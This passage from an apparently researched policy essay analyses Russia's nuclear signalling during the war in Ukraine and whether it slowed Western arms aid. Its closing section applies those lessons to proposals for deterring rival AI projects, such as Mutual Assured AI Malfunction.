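- **He never intended to do it.** On this view the signals were only meant to frighten, and the generals' discussions were ordinary contingency planning.

The third explanation has the most direct support, because the collapse that American officials feared didn't happen. But it doesn't fully explain why Putin chose a humiliating retreat from Kherson, a regional capital he had declared Russian six weeks earlier, over a nuclear strike. He could also have been influenced by fear of Western retaliation, fear of losing India and China, or a belief that a nuclear strike wouldn't have saved the city. Only Russian records could show which of these mattered to him.

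### Weapons in Belarus

After 2022, Russian officials kept issuing nuclear warnings about particular Western weapons and about attacks on Crimea, but the warnings were less urgent. Moscow also took more lasting steps. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals. On March 25, he announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, its ally on Ukraine's northern border.

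Belarus had dropped its constitutional commitment to remain non-nuclear in a referendum on the day of Putin's alert order. Putin compared the plan to American nuclear sharing with NATO allies and said Russia would keep control of the weapons. In June 2023 he said the first warheads had arrived. It is unclear what Russia keeps there now, since *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage site that still appears to be nearing completion. Russia could already hit the same targets from its own territory, so the deployment probably did more to unsettle NATO than to strengthen Russia's forces.

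### What the 2024 doctrine added

Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine on November 19, 2024, two days after news broke that Washington had let Ukraine fire American missiles deeper into Russia. He had outlined the changes in September, so that decision did not prompt them, though he may have timed their release to respond to it. The table compares the new doctrine's conditions for nuclear use with those in the 2020 version.

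| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile launch | Reliable data on a launch against Russia or its allies | Essentially unchanged |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Used against Russia or its allies | Also covers Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Attack on critical sites | One that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response | Essentially unchanged |
| Conventional attack | One that threatens "the very existence" of the Russian state | One that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
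| Massed air attack | Not listed | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border |

Under a separate clause, if a non-nuclear state such as Ukraine attacks Russia with the participation or support of a nuclear state, Russia will regard it as a joint attack by both. A nuclear response would still depend on the conditions in the table, but Russia is signalling to the United States, Britain and France that it may hold them responsible for what Ukraine does with their help.

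The new wording lowers the stated threshold, since a country can lose territory without ceasing to exist. It also leaves Putin wide discretion. Ukrainian troops had been occupying part of Russia's Kursk region for three months when he signed the document, and he evidently didn't think that called for a nuclear strike. Kristensen and colleagues note that the doctrine's "territories" may or may not include the annexed parts of Ukraine, and that nobody outside Russia knows whether the armed forces changed their actual plans.

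### The Oreshnik strike

Two days after approving the doctrine, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not. Putin said the strike was a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles, and claimed a right to attack military sites in countries that allowed such use.

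Russia had already fired several types of nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine, including the Iskander and the Kinzhal. The Oreshnik stood out because its range covers most of Europe and because Putin publicly presented it as a message to the West. Russia notified the United States about half an hour before the launch, through a channel meant to prevent nuclear accidents. It wanted to alarm Western governments without having them mistake the missile for a nuclear attack.

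### How many threats there were

The published totals differ partly because researchers were counting different things.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of America | February 2022 to December 2024 | Russian "nuclear threats" | 135 |
| CSIS | First 18 months of the war | Russian and Western statements, policies and military moves | Nearly 450 |
| SWP and Peace Research Center Prague | Autumn 2021 to January 2025 | Russian and Western statements and actions | 452 |

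CSIS recorded about 25 items a month and the German-Czech project about 11. The early months may have been busier, but a gap that large suggests the two teams also had different rules about what to include.

The German-Czech project is the most useful of the three because it sorts the signals by type. Liviu Horovitz of SWP and Michal Smetana of the Prague center released its data in March 2026 as *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in the War Against Ukraine*. They use eight categories for Russian signals and eight for Western ones. SWP's *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics* defines the first Russian category as statements that restate established doctrine or red lines.

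Most Russian signals belong to another category, "nuclear escalation-risk signaling." According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war*, these statements are meant to make nuclear danger seem uncontrollable more than to threaten a particular strike. A September 2022 remark by Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov seems to fit. He said that American support for Kyiv risked a direct clash between the largest nuclear powers, with "catastrophic consequences," but not that Russia would launch anything. Such signaling is a mostly verbal form of what Schelling called brinkmanship. Western governments mainly tried to deter nuclear use, defend the norm against it and reduce tensions.

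Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats, but Perkovich takes few of them seriously. He worries that calling them all threats will either scare governments out of resisting aggression or leave governments too jaded to notice a real one.

A raw total also gives every speaker equal weight. Kristensen and colleagues write that only Putin, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to have the briefcases used to authorize a launch, and that Putin's order needs a second signature from one of the other two. A speech by Putin therefore deserves far more attention than the call for tactical nuclear strikes that Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, made in autumn 2022.

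The evidence on timing is more consistent. CSIS found that Russian officials stepped up their nuclear signalling when the war was going badly for them. Matlé and Rácz also link Russia's suddenly announced nuclear exercise of 19–21 May 2026 to setbacks in the war, and they thought it unlikely to be a cover for nuclear escalation. A burst of signals may therefore reflect Russia's difficulties more than its plans, though a government in serious trouble is also the one most likely to carry out a threat.

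### The signals of late 2026

By autumn 2026, Russia's most explicit threat was about Kaliningrad, its region on the Baltic Sea between Poland and Lithuania, rather than aid to Ukraine. In late September, several Russian embassies accused NATO of preparing to blockade the region. The Associated Press reported in *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal* (ABC News, 2026) that the embassy in Ireland said Russia was ready to use "all its arsenal, including nuclear weapons," if NATO tried to cut Kaliningrad off. NATO denied planning a blockade.

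On October 1, at the Valdai forum in Moscow, Putin said the warning was "written correctly," but his own version was narrower. He said that a direct attack on Kaliningrad or other Russian territory would immediately raise the question of using all Russia's weapons. He didn't say that the weapons would be nuclear, and he didn't mention a blockade in that sentence, which left him room to treat one as something less than an attack.

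Elsewhere in his remarks, Putin warned that ever harsher retaliation leads to "a fatal point of no return," according to Reuters' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). *Putin Urged Avoiding the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from the state news agency RIA Novosti, reports that he also compared nuclear weapons to a gun on the wall that will eventually go off, and said this had to be avoided.

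On November 19 Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it sets no date and doesn't mention Ukraine. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Russia had signed the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats, so the declaration is a poor guide to what Moscow will say next.

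Four days later Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on nuclear weapons in a Moscow law journal. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) presented it as a warning that Ukraine and NATO had passed the threshold for a preemptive strike. The Russian wording, reported in *Medvedev Said Kyiv and NATO Had Already Created Conditions for a Nuclear Strike* (Kashevarova, 2026), is milder. Medvedev says that Russia's opponents had "formally" created such conditions in a number of cases, but that the president always weighs all the factors, including whether a response would be proportionate.

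With this argument, Medvedev in effect conceded that the doctrine's conditions had been met without a nuclear response, which gives NATO less reason to fear meeting them again. He also stretched the doctrine. According to Rutkovskaya's *Medvedev Named the Condition for a Preemptive Nuclear Strike* (2026), he wrote that it in effect allows a "preventive" nuclear strike if Russia's existence is threatened or the country has suffered "unacceptable damage." Neither phrase appears among the five conditions. In another passage, which concerned aid directly, he warned that the West could force Russia to strike Ukraine with nuclear missiles by supplying Kyiv with nuclear weapons, openly or secretly, as Yuzhny Federalny's *Medvedev Stated the Condition for a Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine* (2026) reports.

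Russia seems to have been calmer in private. In late November Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and peace envoy, said Putin had assured American negotiators that he didn't intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Lemon reports in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* that the next day Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war." If Kushner's account is right, Moscow was reassuring the White House about Ukraine while its diplomats tried to alarm others about a war with NATO.

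## Whether Russia's signals limited the aid

More than four years of Russian nuclear signals have not stopped Western governments from arming Ukraine. But Moscow also wanted to keep NATO from intervening and, as Chyba notes, to limit the quantity, quality and use of Western weapons. NATO forces stayed out of the war, and many weapons reached Ukraine late or with restrictions. Nuclear fear explains why NATO stayed out much better than it explains why weapons arrived late.

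### Why NATO did not fight

Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's Military Committee from 2021 to 2025, told Euromaidan Press that if Russia had not had nuclear weapons, "we would have gone in pretty quickly" (*US warned Russia it would “be very, very sorry”*). Jyri Lavikainen, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls Russian nuclear blackmail the primary reason NATO has not intervened.

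The timing suggests that Russia's arsenal mattered more than its threats. Janice Gross Stein reports in *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) that President Biden made avoiding a war with Russia a priority as early as October 2021. Before the invasion and Putin's warning of February 24, he had already ruled out sending American troops. This fits what Perkovich calls general deterrence, which requires no announcement. After the invasion, Biden also refused to enforce a no-fly zone because NATO and Russian pilots might have fought each other.

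In February 2024, President Macron said he could not rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine. Putin responded on February 29 by warning of nuclear conflict and the destruction of civilization. Germany and Poland had already rejected Macron's idea by then, according to the dates in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025), so Putin's speech can't have caused their refusal. However, the Kremlin's spokesman had warned on February 27 that such a deployment would make war with NATO inevitable.

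Bauer's claim that NATO would have fought a Russia without nuclear weapons is plausible, since an American-led coalition fought Iraq for Kuwait, which, like Ukraine, was not a NATO member. But Russia's army was much more formidable than Iraq's, and even a purely conventional war against it would have been terrible enough to make many governments hesitate. Chyba notes that it is similarly hard to tell whether Russia has refrained from openly attacking NATO's supply lines because it fears nuclear weapons or simply because it fears war with a stronger alliance.

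### The timeline of aid decisions

The table covers four kinds of weapon and the permission to fire American weapons into Russia. HIMARS is a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and ATACMS is a longer-range missile that HIMARS can fire.

| Aid | Ukraine's request | Refusal and stated reason | Approval | Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS | By May 2022 | May 30, 2022: Biden would not send rockets "that can strike into Russia" | By June 1, 2022, with shorter-range rockets | Angry statements |
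| Western tanks | By March 2022 | January 2023: the Pentagon called the Abrams costly and hard to maintain; Germany did not want to act alone | January 2023, by Britain, the United States and Germany | Angry statements |
| F-16 jets | March 2022, for combat aircraft in general | Early 2023: Biden said Ukraine did not need them yet | May 2023, for training and deliveries by allies | Called it "an unacceptable escalation" |
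| ATACMS | By July 2022 | July 2022: the danger of a third world war; in 2025 a former official cited low stocks instead | Autumn 2023 for a shorter-range version, early 2024 for a longer-range one | Warned against it in September 2022 |
| Strikes inside Russia | Publicly by spring 2024 | May 31, 2022: Biden was "not encouraging or enabling" them | May 2024 near Kharkiv, November 2024 for deeper strikes | Threatened "fatal consequences," then fired the Oreshnik missile at Ukraine |

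Ukraine eventually got everything in the table, though the waits varied widely, and Russia did not openly attack a NATO country over any of it. Biden's refusal to send rocket systems lasted about a day because he objected to the range of the rockets, not the launcher. AFP's *Biden rules out sending rocket systems 'that can strike into Russia'* (2022) reported his refusal on May 30. The next day the administration agreed to send HIMARS after Ukraine gave "assurances" that it would not fire into Russia, according to RFE/RL. The assurances mattered as well as the range, because HIMARS could still reach targets just across the border. Ukraine waited two years for permission to strike there, then used HIMARS to destroy air defenses.

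### Nuclear fear and the other reasons for delay

American officials quoted by Allison said they asked of each weapon, "Do they need it? Can they use it? Do we have it?" They also asked how Russia would respond. Only that last question concerns escalation, so a late delivery does not by itself show that nuclear fear caused the delay.

The F-16s show how much delay can come from causes other than Russia's signals. The first jets arrived in the summer of 2024, more than a year after Biden approved the training. Training pilots, arranging maintenance and getting jets from allies therefore took about as long as the political decision had. Stein thinks shortages and training would have slowed many deliveries anyway. Ukraine was using up shells and missiles faster than Western factories could replace them.

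The official explanation for withholding ATACMS changed. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Biden was not prepared to send the missiles. He said one American goal was to avoid "heading down the road towards a third world war," according to the Kyiv Independent's *US not prepared to provide Ukraine with ATACMS*. The Washington Examiner's *Biden adviser embraces effort to weaken Russia and make example of Putin* reported the same reason.

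Espreso's *Former Biden advisor explains U.S. delay in supplying ATACMS to Ukraine* (2025) reports that by April 2025 Sullivan was saying the Pentagon had told Biden it did not have enough ATACMS for both itself and Ukraine. When a questioner brought up the fear of a world war, he replied, "I don't think I've ever said that about ATACMS," according to Ukrainian News' *Biden administration did not provide Ukraine with ATACMS immediately*. The 2022 reports contradict him on this, but the shortage could still have been real. He had good reason in 2022 to avoid telling Russia and China that American stocks were low, and in 2025 to avoid suggesting that Russian intimidation had worked. We therefore can't tell from his two statements how much the shortage and the fear of escalation each affected the decision.

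The ban on strikes inside Russia is better evidence of fear than the refusals to send weapons. Ukraine already had the weapons, so a need for training doesn't explain the ban, and limiting where Ukraine could aim them did little to conserve missiles. The ban also lasted about two and a half years, longer than any refusal in the table. Allison infers that Biden worried Russia would treat regular attacks with American missiles as a NATO attack on its homeland.

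A Russian reprisal for such attacks might have been conventional at first, but American officials were clearly thinking about nuclear weapons too. General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that escalation was on his mind every day because Russia has "the capability to destroy humanity." He was describing Russia's arsenal, not a particular threat. Stein concludes that Russia's manipulation of uncertainty limited the scope and pace of aid. She bases this partly on officials telling her they had to show restraint toward a large nuclear power, but she concedes that nobody can know what Washington would have sent if Russia had kept quiet. Milley's and the other officials' statements are therefore good evidence that fear of war with a nuclear power restricted the aid, and weaker evidence that Russia's *signals* added to that fear.

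Governments also responded differently to Russian pressure. In May 2023 Britain sent Ukraine Storm Shadow cruise missiles that could reach Crimea. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, consistently refused to send the Taurus, a German missile with a range of 500 kilometers. Moscow threatened both countries, and at one point claimed it could lawfully strike the German factories that make the Taurus. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and Germany does not, which may explain part of the difference, but a comparison of only two countries cannot separate that effect from Scholz's personal caution.

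### Failure, partial success or a large gain

*Russia's Failed Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine* (Arndt, Horovitz and Onderco, 2023) is mainly about Russia's attempt in autumn 2022 to coerce Ukraine into submission, or at least into limiting its military operations. Ukraine kept advancing, so the paper's verdict that the attempt failed is hard to dispute, but it is little evidence about whether Russia's threats led Washington to withhold missiles.

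There is also a strong case that Russia's signals failed on Western aid. Western governments repeatedly crossed supposed red lines, and by 2024 Ukraine was using Western armor to occupy part of Russia. If Moscow's goal was to cut off the aid, it fell far short. A policy brief from Queen's University in Canada argues that two Russian attempts at brinkmanship mostly failed because the allies responded firmly without escalating.

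Allison instead finds that Russian intimidation had "some success in constraining western military aid," even though Western governments resisted it. During the period he studied, which ended in January 2025, NATO did not openly send soldiers to fight in Ukraine, impose a no-fly zone, or let Ukraine use airfields in NATO countries to attack the Russian army. He thinks American policy was too cautious from early 2023, but he says that without records of the decisions, nobody can prove that a particular threat caused a particular restriction.

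Other analysts consider the delays a large gain for Russia. Giles (2023), in *Russian nuclear intimidation*, calls the campaign "a striking success." He points out that Western leaders openly justified withholding essential weapons by citing Russian stories about uncontrollable escalation, although Russia's actual nuclear posture had not changed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, similarly concludes that the threats "delayed and limited Western help" without preventing all of it. Delays matter especially in war, because a tank is worth less if it arrives after the enemy has dug trenches and laid mines.

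Bauer makes the boldest version of the claim. He told Euromaidan Press that the West had practiced "self-restraint" over tanks, HIMARS, F-16s and missiles, and that Ukraine "might have won" if the West had sent different weapons in 2022.

Earlier decisions would probably have mattered more for some weapons on his list than for others. By his own account, HIMARS rockets had already knocked out a bridge and helped trap about 20,000 Russian troops near Kherson in autumn 2022. The F-16s probably could not have arrived in time. If Biden had approved them in March 2022 and the remaining work had taken as long as it eventually did, Ukraine would have received them in mid-2023. Tanks could have arrived sooner, since the first German Leopards came about two months after Germany's decision. ATACMS might also have helped, if the United States had enough to spare. So earlier decisions could have strengthened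 Ukraine's 2022 offensives, but nobody knows whether they would have been enough to win the war.

### Why the warnings lost force

*Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, suggests how the threats could have worked at first and later failed. Fear of escalation led to significant Western restraint in 2022, but that caution had diminished by 2024. Russia's signals were frightening because they were vague, but vagueness is "a wasting asset." As Moscow repeated its warnings without acting on them, Western governments came to see them as calculated attempts at coercion.

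The Biden administration turned this learning into a method. According to Stein, it took a small step, such as sending a somewhat more advanced weapon, and waited for Russia's reaction. If Moscow only complained, the administration considered the next step. Allison quotes a Russian analyst who complained that the Americans were cutting Russia's big red lines into "dozens of small thin red threads." Schelling had described a similar tactic in the 1960s, writing that a state can gently erode a boundary without giving the enemy a dramatic reason to retaliate.

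Some invented numbers show how quickly this can weaken a threat. Suppose an official sees a 20 percent chance that Russia's warnings are sincere, and thinks a sincere Russia would retaliate half the time. Ignoring the first warning then carries a 10 percent risk of retaliation. If Russia doesn't retaliate, the official should lower the chance of sincerity to about 11 percent, which cuts the risk of ignoring the next warning to about 6 percent. After three warnings ignored without retaliation, the risk of ignoring a fourth is about 1.5 percent.

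The calculation assumes that every step tests the same Russian willingness to retaliate. If Putin had one real threshold, such as the loss of Crimea, dozens of steps well short of it could pass without retaliation and reveal very little about what he would do once it was crossed. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat whom Stein quotes, warned that a government advancing in small steps will most likely not know when it has crossed the line.

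Russia also weakened its own threats. It had declared Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions to be Russian territory, but it did not retaliate against NATO when Ukraine struck them with Western weapons. This made it harder to argue that a strike on "Russia" would bring catastrophe. Giles's paper for Chatham House suggests that the Kremlin may have noticed that its threats were losing their effect, since it softened its language in late 2022, though Chinese pressure may also explain the change.

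Western counter-warnings probably made Russia's threats less believable too, by giving Moscow something to lose from carrying them out. In May 2024 Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the Americans had privately threatened to destroy Russia's positions in Ukraine with conventional weapons if it set off a nuclear weapon, even one that killed nobody. Lavikainen argues that American nuclear deterrence allowed the West to resist coercion over aid. But the private warnings date from the war's first year, and the ban on strikes inside Russia lasted about two years longer, so the warnings alone did not remove American caution.

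Russia's own actions may also explain several of the approvals, even if its threats hadn't lost force. Washington allowed strikes across the border in May 2024 after Russia stepped up attacks on the Kharkiv region from its own territory, and allowed deeper strikes that autumn after thousands of North Korean troops joined the war. In terms of critical risk, these events raised the value of what was at stake, so a government might accept more danger without believing that the danger had shrunk. Probably the threats lost force and the stakes also rose, but the public evidence doesn't show which change mattered more.

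### Whether small steps show that deterrence worked

The gradual increases in aid can also be evidence that Russia's deterrent was working. The United States paused to check Moscow's reaction, whereas a government that felt no fear would have sent whatever it could spare as soon as Ukraine could use it. The pauses harmed Ukraine, and Real Clear Defense's *Escalation Without Detonation* (2026) reports that Zelensky has blamed the hesitation and delays for contributing to a longer and bloodier war.

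It is reasonable to argue that Russia's signals slowed the aid. The argument that they limited the amount is weaker, since a fully effective threat would have stopped the successive steps instead of only delaying them. Russia gained time, but Ukraine's supporters eventually lifted each restriction. How much that time was worth depends on what Ukraine could have done with the weapons had they arrived sooner.

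Critics often add that the West could safely have moved faster, because Russia never retaliated. Stein replies that the West's restraint may be one reason Russia didn't retaliate. Moscow did not attack the supply convoys on NATO territory, perhaps because the alliance was stronger, and perhaps also because Biden had said from the start that NATO would not attack Russian forces unless they attacked first. In her view, critics who insist that Putin was bluffing have little or no evidence about his intentions.

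She is right that a quiet outcome can't prove a bolder policy would have been safe. But the British example suggests there was some room to go faster. Britain sent Storm Shadow about a year before Washington let Ukraine use long-range ATACMS, and Russia did not attack Britain in response. This supports Allison's view that American policy was too cautious from 2023 more strongly than it supports the claim that the West could have sent everything in 2022, when officials knew far less about how Russia would react.

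### The Trump administration

In the opinion article *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, Desyatnikov (2026) argues that Russia's nuclear signals constrained Biden but failed against Trump, who returned to office in January 2025.

For about nine months, however, Trump gave Moscow much of what it wanted. Desyatnikov writes that Trump delayed major weapons deliveries and sanctions because he believed restraint would help bring a peace deal. Vice President Vance also warned about a third world war. If the hope for a deal was the main reason, nuclear fear had little to do with the weakening of American pressure on Russia. Any future cut in aid could likewise have a cause other than nuclear fear.

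Other evidence from the same year suggests that Russia's nuclear signals constrained aid less. In May 2025 Ukraine's Western allies disclosed that they had lifted all remaining range limits on the weapons they supplied. On August 1, after Medvedev alluded to Russia's strategic nuclear systems on social media, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines repositioned. Real Clear Defense praises the move for exposing Russia's bluff. The order showed that Trump was willing to respond to Medvedev with a nuclear signal of his own, but no decision about aid depended on it.

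Desyatnikov relies most on the events of October 2025, when Trump imposed his first major sanctions on Russia. Days later, Putin announced tests of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Trump seems to have mistaken these for tests of nuclear explosives and ordered the Pentagon to resume its own nuclear testing. The Kremlin then had to clarify that the tests had not involved nuclear explosions.

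The episode embarrassed Moscow, but it is weak evidence about whether Russia's signals limited the aid. The sanctions came before the announcements, so the announcements could not have prevented them. Trump's reaction concerned nuclear testing, not weapons for Ukraine. The episode is better evidence that a nuclear signal can provoke a response its sender did not want.

### Which records would separate the explanations

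Records of White House deliberations would help most, especially those on ATACMS from July 2022 to early 2024 and on strikes inside Russia from 2022 to November 2024. If Sullivan's later account is right, Pentagon memos from 2022 should recommend against sending the missiles and give stock levels as the reason. If Russian signals drove the decisions, officials should have cited particular statements or exercises and become more cautious after them. If Russia's arsenal alone made officials cautious, their caution should have stayed about the same whether Moscow threatened or reassured them.

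Intelligence assessments from before and after each approval would show whether officials had become less afraid or had decided that Ukraine's need justified the risk. German records on the Taurus would be a useful comparison, because Scholz faced similar threats for years and never approved sending the missile.

Before the archives open, researchers could compare the dates of signals in the German-Czech database with those of requests, refusals and approvals in several countries, to check whether refusals became more common after intense Russian signaling. They would have to account for events at the front, since Russia tended to signal more when it was losing, which was also when Ukraine was asking for weapons to exploit its success.

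Russian records would instead show what Moscow hoped to get from its threats. The threats failed badly if Putin expected them to end Western aid, but he may think they worked if his advisers had told him that a few months' delay would be enough to save the front in 2022.

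## What the record implies for nuclear threats against AI development

Russia tried to limit weapons deliveries to Ukraine that had already begun. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI program would face a similar problem, because the work would already be under way. Its main fear would be superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Some strategists think the first country to build it could dominate all others.

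### What people have proposed

The best-known plan for deterring a rival's AI project comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would sit still while a rival gained a monopoly on superintelligence, and that each would threaten to sabotage any project that came close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It has an escalation ladder with five rungs:

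1. Spy on AI developers.
2. Sabotage their work covertly, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Launch open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Attack those sites physically, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary.
5. Move to "broader hostilities," by threatening things unrelated to AI or climbing escalation ladders that already exist.

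No rung explicitly includes nuclear weapons, but the top one could involve them, because any existing escalation ladder between the United States and Russia or China ends in nuclear war.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction, and they worry that superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear arsenal, perhaps by locating its submarines. They also recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union. They say they are analyzing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

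Two years earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, had called in TIME for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described this as a call to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that refused to stop. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons.

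In Yudkowsky's plan, the owner of the data center would make the nuclear threat, to deter an attack on its own territory. That is the most believable kind of nuclear threat. Schelling might still have called the plan brinkmanship, since the allies would be announcing that they would rather run a shared risk of nuclear war than give way.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers what China might do to stop an American AI project. The two most extreme options are tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across much of the United States. Delaney thinks both are far less likely than cyberattacks.

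There is little sign that governments are thinking along these lines. In April 2025, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* asked why nobody had yet gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.) Early in 2026, Mazarr judged in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project at the research organization RAND, that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of preventive attack. This evidence is indirect and can't rule out a private threat. The official statement closest to a nuclear threat against AI development is the British reservation about emerging technologies, but it only lets Britain reconsider a promise not to make nuclear threats.

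### Halting work and holding a line

Demanding that a rival shut down its training runs is compellence, because the rival would have to stop something it is already doing, while warning a rival not to cross a line it hasn't reached is deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing that line at an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their own successors with no human involvement.

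A government can obey that warning quietly by continuing its existing work and saying that it never planned a recursion, much as the Soviet Union could deny that it had ever meant to invade Western Europe. This is an advantage of drawing the line at conduct that has not yet begun.

But AI developers keep moving toward the line. MIRI notes that progress toward self-improving AI is already under way and will probably continue smoothly. When a laboratory is one step short of the line, a warning not to cross it is nearly the same as an order to stop work. So a threat that began as deterrence could turn into compellence without either government changing its position.

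The two sides would also disagree about who was changing the status quo. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that training an AI system now counts as normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at a data center does not. In a later reply to MAIM's critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. Until norms change, a country ordered to stop would feel it was losing something it had a right to keep.

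This classification is one of the more certain parts of the comparison because it depends only on what the target would have to do. The historical record is less useful for estimating how much better a deterrent threat would work, because researchers have never been able to count deterrent successes reliably.

### The case that AI is an exception

Even Sechser and Fuhrmann concede that a nuclear threat could be believable if the threatener's survival were at stake and it had no other way to protect itself. A government that expected a rival's AI to permanently end its independence would meet the first condition. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and then treat those rivals however it liked. The rivals would have no reason to trust a promise not to do this.

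The critical-risk formula, which divides the stake by the harm from war, shows how much this could matter. In these invented examples, a nuclear war would leave each side 100 units worse off than getting its way.

| Situation | Threatener's stake | Highest risk it will accept | Target's stake | Highest risk it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary dispute over technology | 2 | 2% | 5 | 5% |
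| Only the threatener fears permanent subjection | 60 | 60% | 10 | 10% |
| Both sides fear permanent subjection | 60 | 60% | 60 | 60% |

The side making the threat has to give up first in an ordinary dispute, but in the second row it can hold out long after the target should have given way.

Stakes this high could make even a deliberate nuclear strike believable. Suppose the threatener was sure that a limited strike would end the rival program, and ignored the international backlash. It should then strike only if it thought the chance of all-out war was below 2 percent for a stake of 2, or below 60 percent for a stake of 60. So there is less reason in this case to share Schelling's doubt that a government would start a nuclear war on purpose.

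### Why the target's stakes rise too

The second row assumes that the target cares much less about its AI program than the threatener does. That might be true if the target saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth. But MIRI points out that the same enormous stakes would also motivate the target. If it stopped developing AI and the threatener continued, the target could itself face permanent subjection.

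In the third row, the threatener has lost its advantage. Either side might give way, and the risk of war could climb much higher first. In the ordinary dispute, the threatener should quit once the risk passes 2 percent, but here neither side has to quit until it reaches 60 percent. Extreme stakes therefore make a nuclear threat more believable but not more likely to work, and they make a failed threat far more dangerous.

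Yudkowsky's reasoning avoids this problem only if the target government shares his beliefs. If it were convinced that superintelligence would kill its own people, it would want to stop anyway. Otherwise, it would see a demand to give up a valuable technology because of someone else's theory.

The formula is sound but limited, and we can't get the numbers for it from any past crisis. None of the ten nuclear compellent threats that Downes and Glaser list was made to stop a country from developing a technology, and none was made by a country that expected a rival to dominate it forever.

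### Whether the fear of subjection would be believed

Sechser and Fuhrmann's example of an exceptional stake was an Indian army marching on Islamabad, a danger everyone could see. The danger from a rival's AI would be a forecast, and the target might not believe that the threatener took the forecast seriously enough to fight a nuclear war over it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by James Fearon, who developed the argument about how crises filter out weakly motivated states. Fearon thinks that even very advanced AI would not free a country from the danger of nuclear retaliation, because the country could not rehearse a perfect first strike and its opponent could respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. If he is right, falling far behind in AI would be very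 bad for a country but would not mean total subjection, because it could still use its nuclear weapons to prevent an invasion.

Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with better sensors and other technologies, can now track mobile targets that used to be safe, including submarines and many missiles. But Bracken also expects rivals to copy or counter each improvement, so no advantage would last long.

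These doubts reduce the stake. If a government would lose 60 units by falling under a rival's control, but thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of that, its stake is 15 and it should accept at most a 15 percent risk of war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than what it can do. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could be as willing to take risks as one that was right.

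China's early nuclear program offers some evidence of how governments behave when a rival is about to gain a frightening new technology. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling the program in the early 1960s. The United States had a huge nuclear advantage, and China had no bomb with which to retaliate. But the United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This suggests that leaders may call a danger intolerable and then accept it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a few bombs would not have given China control over the United States.

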